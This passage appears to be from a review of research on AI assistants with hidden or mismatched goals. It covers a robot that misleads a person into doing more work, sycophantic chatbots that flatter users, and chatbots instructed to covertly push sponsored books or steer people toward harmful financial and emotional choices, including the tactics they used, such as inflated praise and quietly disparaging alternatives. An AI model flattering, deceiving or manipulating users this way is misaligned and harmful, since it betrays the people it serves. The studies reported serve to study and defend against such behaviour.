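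In Bhat and Shi's experiments, the advisers' recommendations were reasonable evidence of their weights. Actions are less reliable evidence when a system chooses them partly for what people will conclude from them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) illustrates this with a person and a robot setting a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, though not both at once. Each gains a point for every plate on the table and loses points for its own effort in each round, equal to a penalty (0.2 for the robot, 0.25 for the person) times the square of the number of plates it carries.

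If the person knows the robot's penalty, the robot carries all four plates. It scores 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4, and the person scores 4. But if the person doesn't know the penalty, the robot can bring one plate in the first round and then stop. The person concludes that carrying plates is very costly for the robot and brings two. With three plates on the table, the robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 2² = 2. The robot brings one plate because that gives it the highest score, given how it predicts the person will react, and not because anyone programmed it to deceive.

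Losey and Sadigh call a person trusting if she assumes that the robot does not choose its actions to influence her. Whether a more suspicious person would do better depends on what she already knows. If she has good reason to think the robot's penalty is low, the single plate doesn't mislead her as it would a trusting person, and she leaves the carrying to the robot. If she initially considers a wide range of penalties equally likely, she carries two plates even if she reasons perfectly. In this example, goal ambiguity lets the robot exploit even suspicious people.

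In another simulation, a robot's misleading behaviour helped the person working with it. The two had to push a table to a target. The robot began by pulling it the wrong way, which convinced the person to take over, and both scored better than when the robot simply pushed towards the target.

Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pole on a moving cart. The robot's objective was to keep the pole upright and to get the person involved. One version always helped balance the pole, while the other deliberately unbalanced it at the start. Participants put in more effort with the second version, although the pole stayed upright less of the time. They also reported adapting their behaviour more, with an average rating of 5.1 out of 7 compared with 3.8.

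Participants felt they understood the two versions about equally well (5.1 for the unbalancing version and 5.5 for the other), but they were much less inclined to think that the unbalancing version shared their goal of keeping the pole upright (3.5 compared with 5.6). Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot had successfully misled them. Participants were certainly wrong if they thought it was not aiming to keep the pole upright. But the rating also included a question about whether the robot had a different objective from theirs, and it did, since it aimed to make them do more of the work. Some participants may have noticed this difference without being able to say what it was. The study shows that such misreading can happen, but ten participants are too few to establish how often.

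### A score that answers a different question

Child welfare staff have had to work with this kind of mismatch in real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners receive reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, but the screeners have to decide whether the child may be in danger now. Removal stands in for serious harm partly because agencies record removals reliably, while much harm goes unrecorded.

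In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff who used a predictive scoring tool and observed them at work. How far staff relied on the tool depended partly on their awareness that its predictions did not match their own objectives. They also weighed the score against details the tool did not have, such as what the caller had said. But they felt pressure from the organisation to follow the score, so their reliance did not simply reflect their opinion of it.

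Because of this mismatch, the score can predict removal badly, or predict it well and still be a poor guide to the decision. Suppose a family has a long history with the agency and a high score, and a neighbour calls because a child has come to school without a coat. The score may predict removal accurately, yet the screener may be right not to investigate this call. Anyone who later checks her decision against removals could count it as an error. In terms of appropriate reliance, she would have rejected output that was accurate but not right for her purpose.

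Staff could apparently still detect some errors of the first kind. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault caused the same tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Like the students with the drone's figure, they had independent information about the case. Neither study compared staff who knew what the score predicted with staff who did not, so they don't show how much that knowledge improved decisions.

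### When approval stands in for good advice

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes approval a stand-in for helpfulness. But people may approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so this training can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sycophancy is harder to notice than the mismatches above because agreement gives the user no obvious reason to check the answer.

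Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that all of these writers were in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on the effects. In the first, 804 people imagined being the writer of one of four such posts and read an AI reply that either supported or criticised the writer's actions. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much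 higher or lower the average ratings were with the supportive AI than with the critical one.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

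People therefore trusted the supportive AI more, but it made them less willing to repair a relationship. In the imagined conflicts, this happened even though outside judges had found the writer at fault. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. The "dependence" in the title refers to the last row of the table, which records what people said they would do after a single session.

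Participants also described the AI as "objective" and "fair" about equally often whether it had supported or criticised them. Many of them apparently saw no ambiguity in the assistant's goal. They thought they were getting an impartial opinion, although the researchers had chosen the verdict before participants typed anything.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026), the version published in *Science*, adds an experiment with 801 people. All of them read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written theirs. The supportive reply had a stronger effect on people who considered its source more objective. This fits the idea that a false belief in impartiality makes sycophancy more harmful, but the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than varying it, so the reply may have influenced both the participants'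 ratings of objectivity and the outcomes. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less, yet it influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for warnings.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare an assistant instructed to defend the user's actions with one instructed to call them unacceptable, which is no more independent. The difference in trust could arise because people like agreement, dislike criticism, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

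Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer a partial answer because they compared a default assistant, which had no special instructions, with an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic version and a strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer to factual questions, the objective version was accurate 82 per cent of the time, the default 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent.

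In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four assistants. In another, 198 people each used one to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default. These results suggest that much of the advantage Cheng and colleagues found came from people's dislike of being contradicted. But the default was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one test, so more flattery may have made little difference. Each version also had only about 50 users per study, too few to detect small differences.

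The harm to judgement did not clearly replicate. How often participants changed their opinions and the quality of their final emails did not differ significantly across the four versions, although people who used the objective version were more likely than default users to lose some confidence in their views. The tasks may explain this, because someone who has quarrelled with a friend has much more reason to welcome support than someone discussing plastic bags.

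### When users can see the mismatch

Strong flattery is fairly easy to spot. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) showed people responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Participants perceived more sycophancy as the flattery increased, but their trust and their opinion of the AI's competence did not rise steadily with it. Moderate agreement is harder to spot, since a user may reasonably take it for sound judgement that happens to favour her. If a student says she likes a brand and the assistant then recommends it, she learns little about whether the assistant considered other brands.

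Some effects may appear too late, or too far from the conversation, for the user to connect them with the assistant. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examined users' relationships in five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that followed participants over time. If talking to friends gradually becomes less rewarding, as the title indicates, a user is likely to blame the friends or herself.

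Comparing several conversations can reveal sycophancy that isn't visible in a single one. One test that Naveed and Fain used describes the same conflict from each side and checks whether the model tells both people they are in the right. Two flatmates who had quarrelled over the washing-up could do the same by comparing the answers they each received. If both had received full support, at least one answer would be suspect. One flatmate could also try this alone by writing the other's account, but she would have to write it fairly, and people who can do that may have less need of the assistant's opinion. A changed verdict would still not prove sycophancy, because two honest accounts of a quarrel often contain different facts.

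## Assistants that serve sellers or hidden objectives

Unlike sycophancy, which can develop without anyone intending it, a conflict of interest is usually deliberate, because the provider or a sponsor earns money when the user makes a particular choice. A student asking about laptops may get advice that someone has paid to change, and whether she notices depends partly on the point at which the payment affects it.

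### How a seller's interest enters a chatbot

A seller can pay for an advertisement next to the answer. For example, the assistant recommends laptop B, and an advertisement for laptop A appears below. If the provider keeps the advertisement separate from the recommendation, the advertiser does not affect what the assistant recommends, and the student can see which part the seller paid for.

A seller can also pay for a place in the answer. The assistant may list five laptops with A at the top, or mention A while explaining how to take lecture notes. Even if it describes A accurately and without enthusiasm, the payment has influenced which laptops the student reads about.

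A provider can also instruct the assistant to persuade. Providers usually give a chatbot a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. If the prompt tells the assistant to make a sponsored laptop sound more attractive, that can also change what it writes about the laptops nobody sponsored. The seller's aim is a hidden objective unless the provider discloses it.

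Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence by comparing the same user in the same situation with and without the seller's intervention:

influence = P(product recommended or chosen, with the intervention) − P(product recommended or chosen, without it)

Suppose an assistant would recommend option A to 200 of 1,000 similar students if nobody paid, and recommends it to 500 after a payment. The payment's influence is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the 500 include the original 200, the payment changed the recommendation for the other 300. A student who knew these figures and was recommended A could conclude only that there was a 60 per cent chance (300 of those 500) that the payment had changed her recommendation, and her own conversation might show no sign of it.

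Qiu and Mei also count cases in which no advertiser pays. A platform may favour its own products, or a seller may write product descriptions that sway the model without the provider's cooperation. An answer can also favour sellers without naming a product. If the assistant warns the student that very light laptops tend to break, it helps everyone who sells heavier ones, and she sees no brand name that might make her suspicious.

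### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's AI products

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States early in 2026. In October, it announced that it was extending them to 89 countries in total and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Only the Free and Go plans carry advertisements. RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week.

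The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's response, with a label. OpenAI is also testing a format with several pictures that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. The company matches submitted advertisements to the topic of the conversation. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports that it may also use past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements if the user has left personalised advertising on. Users can avoid advertisements by paying for a higher plan, or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free one.

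OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that the company optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. The help page adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. When OpenAI announced the test in January, it also said it would not show ads on sensitive topics such as health and politics, or to users it believed to be under 18, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*.

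Qiu and Mei, who reviewed company documents up to May 2026, report that Google's advertisements can appear above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Google draws these advertisements from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns and ranks them with its existing auctions. Microsoft puts advertisements below its Copilot assistant's answers and introduces them by explaining how they relate to the conversation. Anthropic says its assistant Claude will carry no advertisements. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented product in which advertisers bid for a place in the wording of the answer.

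OpenAI's promise is a stated goal. If the company keeps it, advertisers can't buy places within ChatGPT's answers or have the model promote their products. The part about advertisers doesn't cover OpenAI's own interests, however. Some advertisers pay for each click, and a student who gets a complete answer may have less reason to click on an ad. The broader statement about helpfulness would forbid answers that leave her still searching. There is no evidence here that OpenAI produces such answers, but she can't check this from her own conversations. An outside tester could compare answers on the plans with and without advertisements, but would miss a bias common to both.

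Answers and advertisements may also become harder to separate. Reuters reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. An agent that openly represents a laptop manufacturer has a fairly clear goal, but the student would meet it inside a product that promises her answers free of advertisers' influence, and she might expect the same of the agent.

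### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares placement with persuasion in two experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, priced from about 3 to 10 dollars, and chose one to receive after the study. The researchers' software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so these books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Participants choosing at random from the displayed books would have picked a sponsored one 20 per cent of the time.

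One group used an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models. For each request, the chatbot retrieved the five closest matches, one of them sponsored, and showed them in a row that participants could swipe through.

In the placement group, the sponsored book came first in the row, and each book had its original catalogue description. In the persuasion group, the chatbot wrote the descriptions, and the researchers told it to push participants strongly towards the sponsored book without revealing this. In the labelled group, the chatbot had similar instructions to persuade, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and those products had a "Sponsored" label. In the subtle group, the objective was hidden, as in the persuasion group, but the researchers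 told the chatbot to persuade in a way that would not arouse suspicion.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes picked out the books that the system had seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of these books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Share of named books that were sponsored | Average detection score |
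|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the 4.4-point gap between search and chat placement was not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. At least a third of the persuasion group therefore seem to have made a different kind of choice than they would have under placement alone. The five models did not differ significantly within any group.

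The persuasion group's detection score is the product of the two columns before it. About 22.3 per cent of the group noticed bias, and on average 80.1 per cent of the books those people named were sponsored, so the score is 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179. It is low mainly because most of the group said they had noticed nothing. Those who did notice bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

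Some participants report bias even when the chatbot makes no attempt to persuade them, as 10.7 per cent did in the placement group. If these reports count as false alarms, d′, which measures how well people tell two cases apart, is 0.48 for ordinary persuasion and 0.19 for subtle persuasion. The reports did have some basis, because the sponsored book came first. The rate of noticing in the subtle group was not significantly higher than in the placement group, but subtle persuasion also reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 points.

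### What the label changed

The labelled group comes close to an experiment on goal ambiguity, because its participants knew more about what the chatbot was trying to do, while the chatbot used much the same tactics as in the persuasion group. Of these participants, 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than in the persuasion group. That difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The label may therefore have helped somewhat, but the result rules out a return to the placement level.

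The comparison also has a weakness, because participants were not randomly assigned between the labelled and unlabelled persuasion. Salvi and colleagues ran the search, placement and persuasion groups in January and the labelled and subtle groups in February. Both samples came from the same recruitment platform with the same screening, and there is no particular reason to think they differed much. But a difference of a few points between them is quite possible, and the effect of the label was only a few points.

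Only 39.9 per cent of the labelled group said they noticed bias, although the researchers had told all of them that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Participants may instead not have regarded openly promoting a book as "bias". Someone who sees a poster in a bookshop window knows that the shop wants to sell the book, but would probably not call the poster biased. If participants read the question this way, some people in the other groups may also have answered no despite noticing a sales pitch.

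### How the chatbots steered people

Salvi and colleagues classified the tactics used in the three persuasion groups. Two researchers developed the classification scheme by reading conversations, and three language models then applied it to all the conversations. In the persuasion group, the chatbot praised sponsored books with superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than other books, and it linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. It rarely made demonstrably false claims in favour of sponsored books, with a difference of 3 points.

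The chatbot also talked down unsponsored books. It attached warnings or lukewarm remarks to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, ahead of personal appeals. However, the tactics were not assigned at random, so undecided readers may have prompted more of them and also been easier to persuade.

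If the association is causal, it helps explain why steering is hard to notice. A student can see that an assistant is enthusiastic about laptop A, but to see that it has undersold laptop B, she would need to know what a fair description of B looks like. The assistant could be biased without saying anything false about B, for example by mentioning that some owners find B's keyboard shallow while leaving out similar remarks about A.

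### What people did after learning the truth

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, told participants which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again.

| Group | Kept the book before | Kept the book after | Keepers who switched to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 |
| Chat, placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 |
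| Chat, persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 |
| Chat, persuasion with label | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 |

Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion produced genuine conviction, because persuaded participants kept their books at least as often as the others and most still kept them after learning the truth. That conclusion seems too strong. In every group, more than 60 per cent preferred one dollar to a book that cost 7.40 dollars on average, and so few participants can have wanted their book much. Among those who had kept their book, about 17 per cent of the persuasion group gave it up after learning the truth, compared with about 8 per cent of the search group.

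The choice between a book and a dollar also doesn't show whether people would have preferred another book. A participant might choose a sponsored thriller over the dollar but would have liked a history book more if the chatbot had described it properly. The study could have tested this directly by offering to exchange the chosen book for any other the chatbot had shown.

The labelled group's result is again puzzling. Its participants had known about the promotion all along, but their keeping rate fell by 5.0 points, almost exactly as much as in the other persuasion groups. Either they had learned much less from the label than from the final explanation, or they were reacting to the explanation's account of manipulation rather than to the sponsorship.

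### Products woven into ordinary answers

People often consult assistants without meaning to buy anything. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers to everyday requests. The system identified the topic of the conversation, profiled the user, picked one of ten products linked to the topic and instructed the model to mention it where relevant. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and 433 of the answers included the chosen product.

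In their experiment, 179 people used the chatbot for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Each session took about half an hour, including the questionnaires. A third of the participants saw no advertisements, a third saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw the same kind with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the response. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older, weaker GPT-3.5, so each combination had only about 30 people.

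In the groups with advertisements, 67 to 88 per cent of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned two training websites because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the links for references, which made the chatbot seem better informed. In the labelled groups, half of the 58 participants did not notice the "Sponsored" link, and only four clicked on it.

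Participants rated the chatbot before the researchers mentioned advertising. Those who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than those who saw no advertisements, and tended to trust it more. Ratings were lower on every dimension when the advertisements were labelled, but credibility, helpfulness and trust were still rated higher than with no advertisements. The label therefore seems to have removed some of an undeserved advantage, though the groups were so small that the order could partly reflect chance. Advertisements gave GPT-3.5 no such advantage, perhaps because it inserted products more clumsily.

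Participants gave much harsher opinions once they were asked about advertising. They called it manipulative and intrusive, and 22 said that advertisements or product placement had reduced their trust. These remarks are evidence that people object to the idea, but not that the advertisements bothered them at the time. Some had clearly objected earlier, since about 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising during the session. One complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. That may have been true of the model, but it hardly answered the participant's question.

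Advertising in a chatbot's answers can harm users even if they buy nothing. When a teacher asked for help with a cover letter, the chatbot added a sentence about creating classroom materials with Canva, a design service. The advertisement made the letter worse, and an employer might have read it as a fact about the applicant.

### Agents with instructions to cause a bad decision

Neither experiment shows that users chose badly, because nobody knows which book or meal plan was best for them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used decisions that had a right answer. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend). Every situation came with a description of the person's needs and four options, one good and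 three harmful.

In the financial situations, the harmful options were an offer that resembled an online scam, an over-budget product with needless features, and a product with a low initial price but subscription fees that eventually made it cost more. In the emotional situations, they were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to an AI agent for at least ten turns.

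A neutral agent had instructions to help the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden target among the harmful options and earned 100 points for reaching it, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
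|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results. Its abstract gives 35.8 per cent for harmful shifts with the neutral financial agent and 62.3 per cent with the manipulative one, a gap of about 27 points instead of 33. By either set of figures, the manipulative agents produced considerable overreliance. The neutral agent was an imperfect baseline, though, because more than a quarter of financial decisions moved in the wrong direction after participants talked to it.

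Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway users and that sophisticated tactics add little. But even the agent without the list of tactics was told to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply. The comparison shows that the list made no detectable difference to an agent already trying to exploit weaknesses, so an assistant with only a commercial preference might do less harm.

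Most participants nonetheless found the manipulative agents helpful. In financial decisions, 86.8 per cent said so of the manipulative agent and 78.9 per cent of the one with tactics, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. Some participants mentioned hidden motives in their written comments without being asked. In financial decisions, 13.2 per cent did so after using the manipulative agent and 28.9 per cent after using the one with tactics, but none did after using the neutral agent. In emotional situations, the figures were 8.1 per cent for the manipulative agent, 9.7 per cent for the one with tactics and 2.5 per cent for the neutral one, and the differences were not significant. The tactics may therefore have made participants more suspicious of the agent in financial decisions without making it more effective.

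People mention a suspicion less often in a general comment than in reply to a direct question, so these percentages are better read as a minimum and are not comparable with the 22.3 per cent who noticed bias in the book experiment. Even so, many participants must have changed to a harmful option without voicing any doubt about the agent's purpose.

### Why so few people notice

Low detection could mean that users trusted the assistant too much, that they weren't paying attention, or that they noticed the promotion and didn't mind. The difference matters because users who trust too much need to know more about the assistant's goal, while those who don't mind may already know enough.

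Inattention partly explains why people fail to notice bias. Half of the people who could have seen the "Sponsored" link in Tang and colleagues' study missed it. But Salvi and colleagues excluded everyone who failed either of two attention checks, and their remaining participants still reported little bias. They may reasonably have focused on the books rather than the assistant.

The three studies provide less direct evidence of misplaced trust than their results might suggest. The participant who took two sponsored websites for popular ones did misunderstand why they appeared. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people who trusted AI more also made somewhat more harmful financial decisions, but the relationship was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). None of the studies varied trust while keeping the persuasion the same, so they can't show how much of the failure to notice was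 due to trust.

For the books, many people quite plausibly did not mind the promotion, since all five suggestions matched the request reasonably well and one thriller may be about as good as another. The label provides a rough test. If participants had chosen sponsored books only because they didn't know about the promotion, telling them should have removed most of the 34.4 points that persuasion added. The label removed 5.7 points, or about 17 per cent, and at most about 44 per cent at the favourable end of the confidence interval. This assumes that participants took in the warning, and some probably didn't, but the result suggests that the chatbot's arguments worked on many people who knew it had a reason to make them. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that flattering replies influenced people just as much when they trusted the source less.

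Misplaced trust is a more plausible explanation of the financial decisions than indifference, as is the difficulty of comparing four products while the assistant argues for the wrong one. The harmful options were over budget, hard to verify or more expensive in the long run, so participants had little reason to be indifferent to them, except that the money was imaginary.

### From free books to expensive laptops

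Participants in the book experiment paid nothing for their choice, and a bad one would have wasted at most a few evenings. Someone spending 1,400 euros on a laptop would probably compare prices and read reviews, and might resist the same persuasion better. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed the most obvious protection against a misleading description.

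Other differences suggest that persuasion could be stronger for the student than it was in the experiment. Frequent readers know their own taste in books, whereas the student is asking partly because she can't judge laptops. A real seller would also promote a laptop to people already inclined to buy it, while the experiment in effect chose customers at random. Such targeting could make the persuasion stronger, although it could also make the recommendation more suitable. The study covered only a single session of about eleven minutes.

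The persuasion results also come from a practice that OpenAI says it does not use. The researchers told their chatbot to push sponsored books as hard as it could, while ads in ChatGPT are labelled and appear below an answer that, according to the company, advertisers cannot influence. Of the five groups, chat placement is closest to ChatGPT's approach, although it put unlabelled products among the recommendations, and it changed choices only slightly. The persuasion groups are better evidence of how much a provider could gain by breaking a promise like OpenAI's, and of how few users would probably notice.

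## Labels and warnings that disclose the goal

If users rarely notice what an assistant is promoting, the obvious remedy is to tell them. A disclosure is information for users about an assistant's goal, sponsor or method of influence. It helps only if the user sees it, understands it, connects it to a particular answer and makes a different decision.

Suppose the shop's laptop assistant carries the line "Manufacturers may pay us for placement". The student may never read it, or she may think it refers to advertisements beside the answer. Even if she understands it, she may not suspect that it explains the warm remark about laptop A's keyboard. If she does suspect that, she may still buy A because she doesn't know what she would have bought otherwise. If half of the users who reached each of these four steps got past it, only one in 16 would decide differently.

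A weak overall result therefore doesn't show at which step a disclosure failed. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, it failed at the first step for half of the people shown labelled advertisements, because they never noticed the "Sponsored" link. Even when people get through all four steps, their new decision can be worse than the old one.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Much of the evidence on disclosing conflicts of interest concerns human advisers. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe disclosure as the one element common to the policies that different professions have adopted.

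Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the procedure. Some of the 147 students were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The others were estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from about a metre away and received one adviser's suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more when the estimate was high, and one of these groups disclosed this to estimators in a bold sentence under the suggestion.

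The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accurate estimates suggested $16.48. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $20.16 when their incentive was secret and $24.16 when the estimator knew about it. With disclosure, the amount by which their suggestions exceeded their own private estimates rose from $3.32 to more than $7.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The same researchers examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

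The bold sentence was easy to see and understand, and it was directly below the number it concerned. But estimators couldn't learn from it how much to subtract. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $4, so they had to subtract that much more than before just to be no worse off. Cain and colleagues report that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict.

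Real advisers may behave better than these students if they have reputations to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to lose, and they suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found a different problem. In their first experiment, at a research truck in Pittsburgh, one person in each of 120 pairs of strangers advised the other on which of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A had better prizes, and 98 per cent of people in an earlier test preferred it. In one group, the adviser got a roll whichever die the chooser picked, and 93 per cent of choosers picked die A. In the other two groups, the adviser got a roll only if the chooser picked die B, and advisers in one of these groups had to disclose this on the advice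 form.

With the disclosure, 76 per cent of choosers picked die B, compared with 42 per cent without it. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, those who received the disclosure were less likely to think the adviser had put their interests first, but they felt more pressure to help. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a beggar's request for money. Confusion doesn't explain the result, because choosers could see the full list of prizes and, on average, still rated die A's as more attractive.

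This disclosure succeeded at all four steps, and the changed decision was worse for the chooser. Some choosers may have been generous, since the adviser was standing in front of them and most of the prizes were sweets, drinks or five-dollar vouchers. If so, they don't seem to have enjoyed it, because those who received the disclosure were also less pleased with their choice.

In the later experiments, choosers felt less pressure if the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or if the chooser and adviser did not both know about it. They also felt less pressure if they could change their minds later or decide in private.

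### Which of these problems software could share

Nobody in these experiments took advice from software, so applying their results to AI assistants is a prediction. Insufficient discounting should carry over most directly, because it depends on the person receiving the advice. A student who learns that a shop's assistant favours certain brands knows no better than the estimators did how much to discount its recommendations.

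A disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that when bloggers disclosed a conflict, readers trusted their expertise more, even without meeting them, and this made the blog more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A student could similarly take the words "official partner of the manufacturer" as a sign that the assistant knows its laptops.

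An assistant could come to exaggerate without anyone intending it. Suppose a retailer tests several versions of its assistant with a warning on the screen and keeps the one that sells most. That version will be the one that sells best to people who have read the warning, and it may well be pushier than the version the retailer would have kept without the warning. An experiment that fixes the assistant's instructions in advance cannot detect this. A warning could also relieve the guilt of the staff who write the instructions, but it probably wouldn't affect the assistant in this way, because guilt requires a conscience.

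The panhandler effect should be weaker with software because the student decides in private, can close the window and probably doesn't think the assistant wants the commission. For the same reasons, software should also reduce the worry described in the title of *Insinuation Anxiety: Concern That Advice Rejection Will Signal Distrust After Conflict of Interest Disclosures* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018). Both could return if the assistant has a name, acts friendly and often mentions the small family business it works for.

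### Warning people about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested labels on a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. In the experiment, 2,610 people each chatted with it for eight turns about a real conflict from their lives. A control group saw no label, while the other three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout.

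The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third repeated the second and stated that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. This matters because the researchers say recent legislative proposals focus on labels of this kind. The table shows the effects of the other two banners compared with no label, in standard deviations.

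| Rating | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
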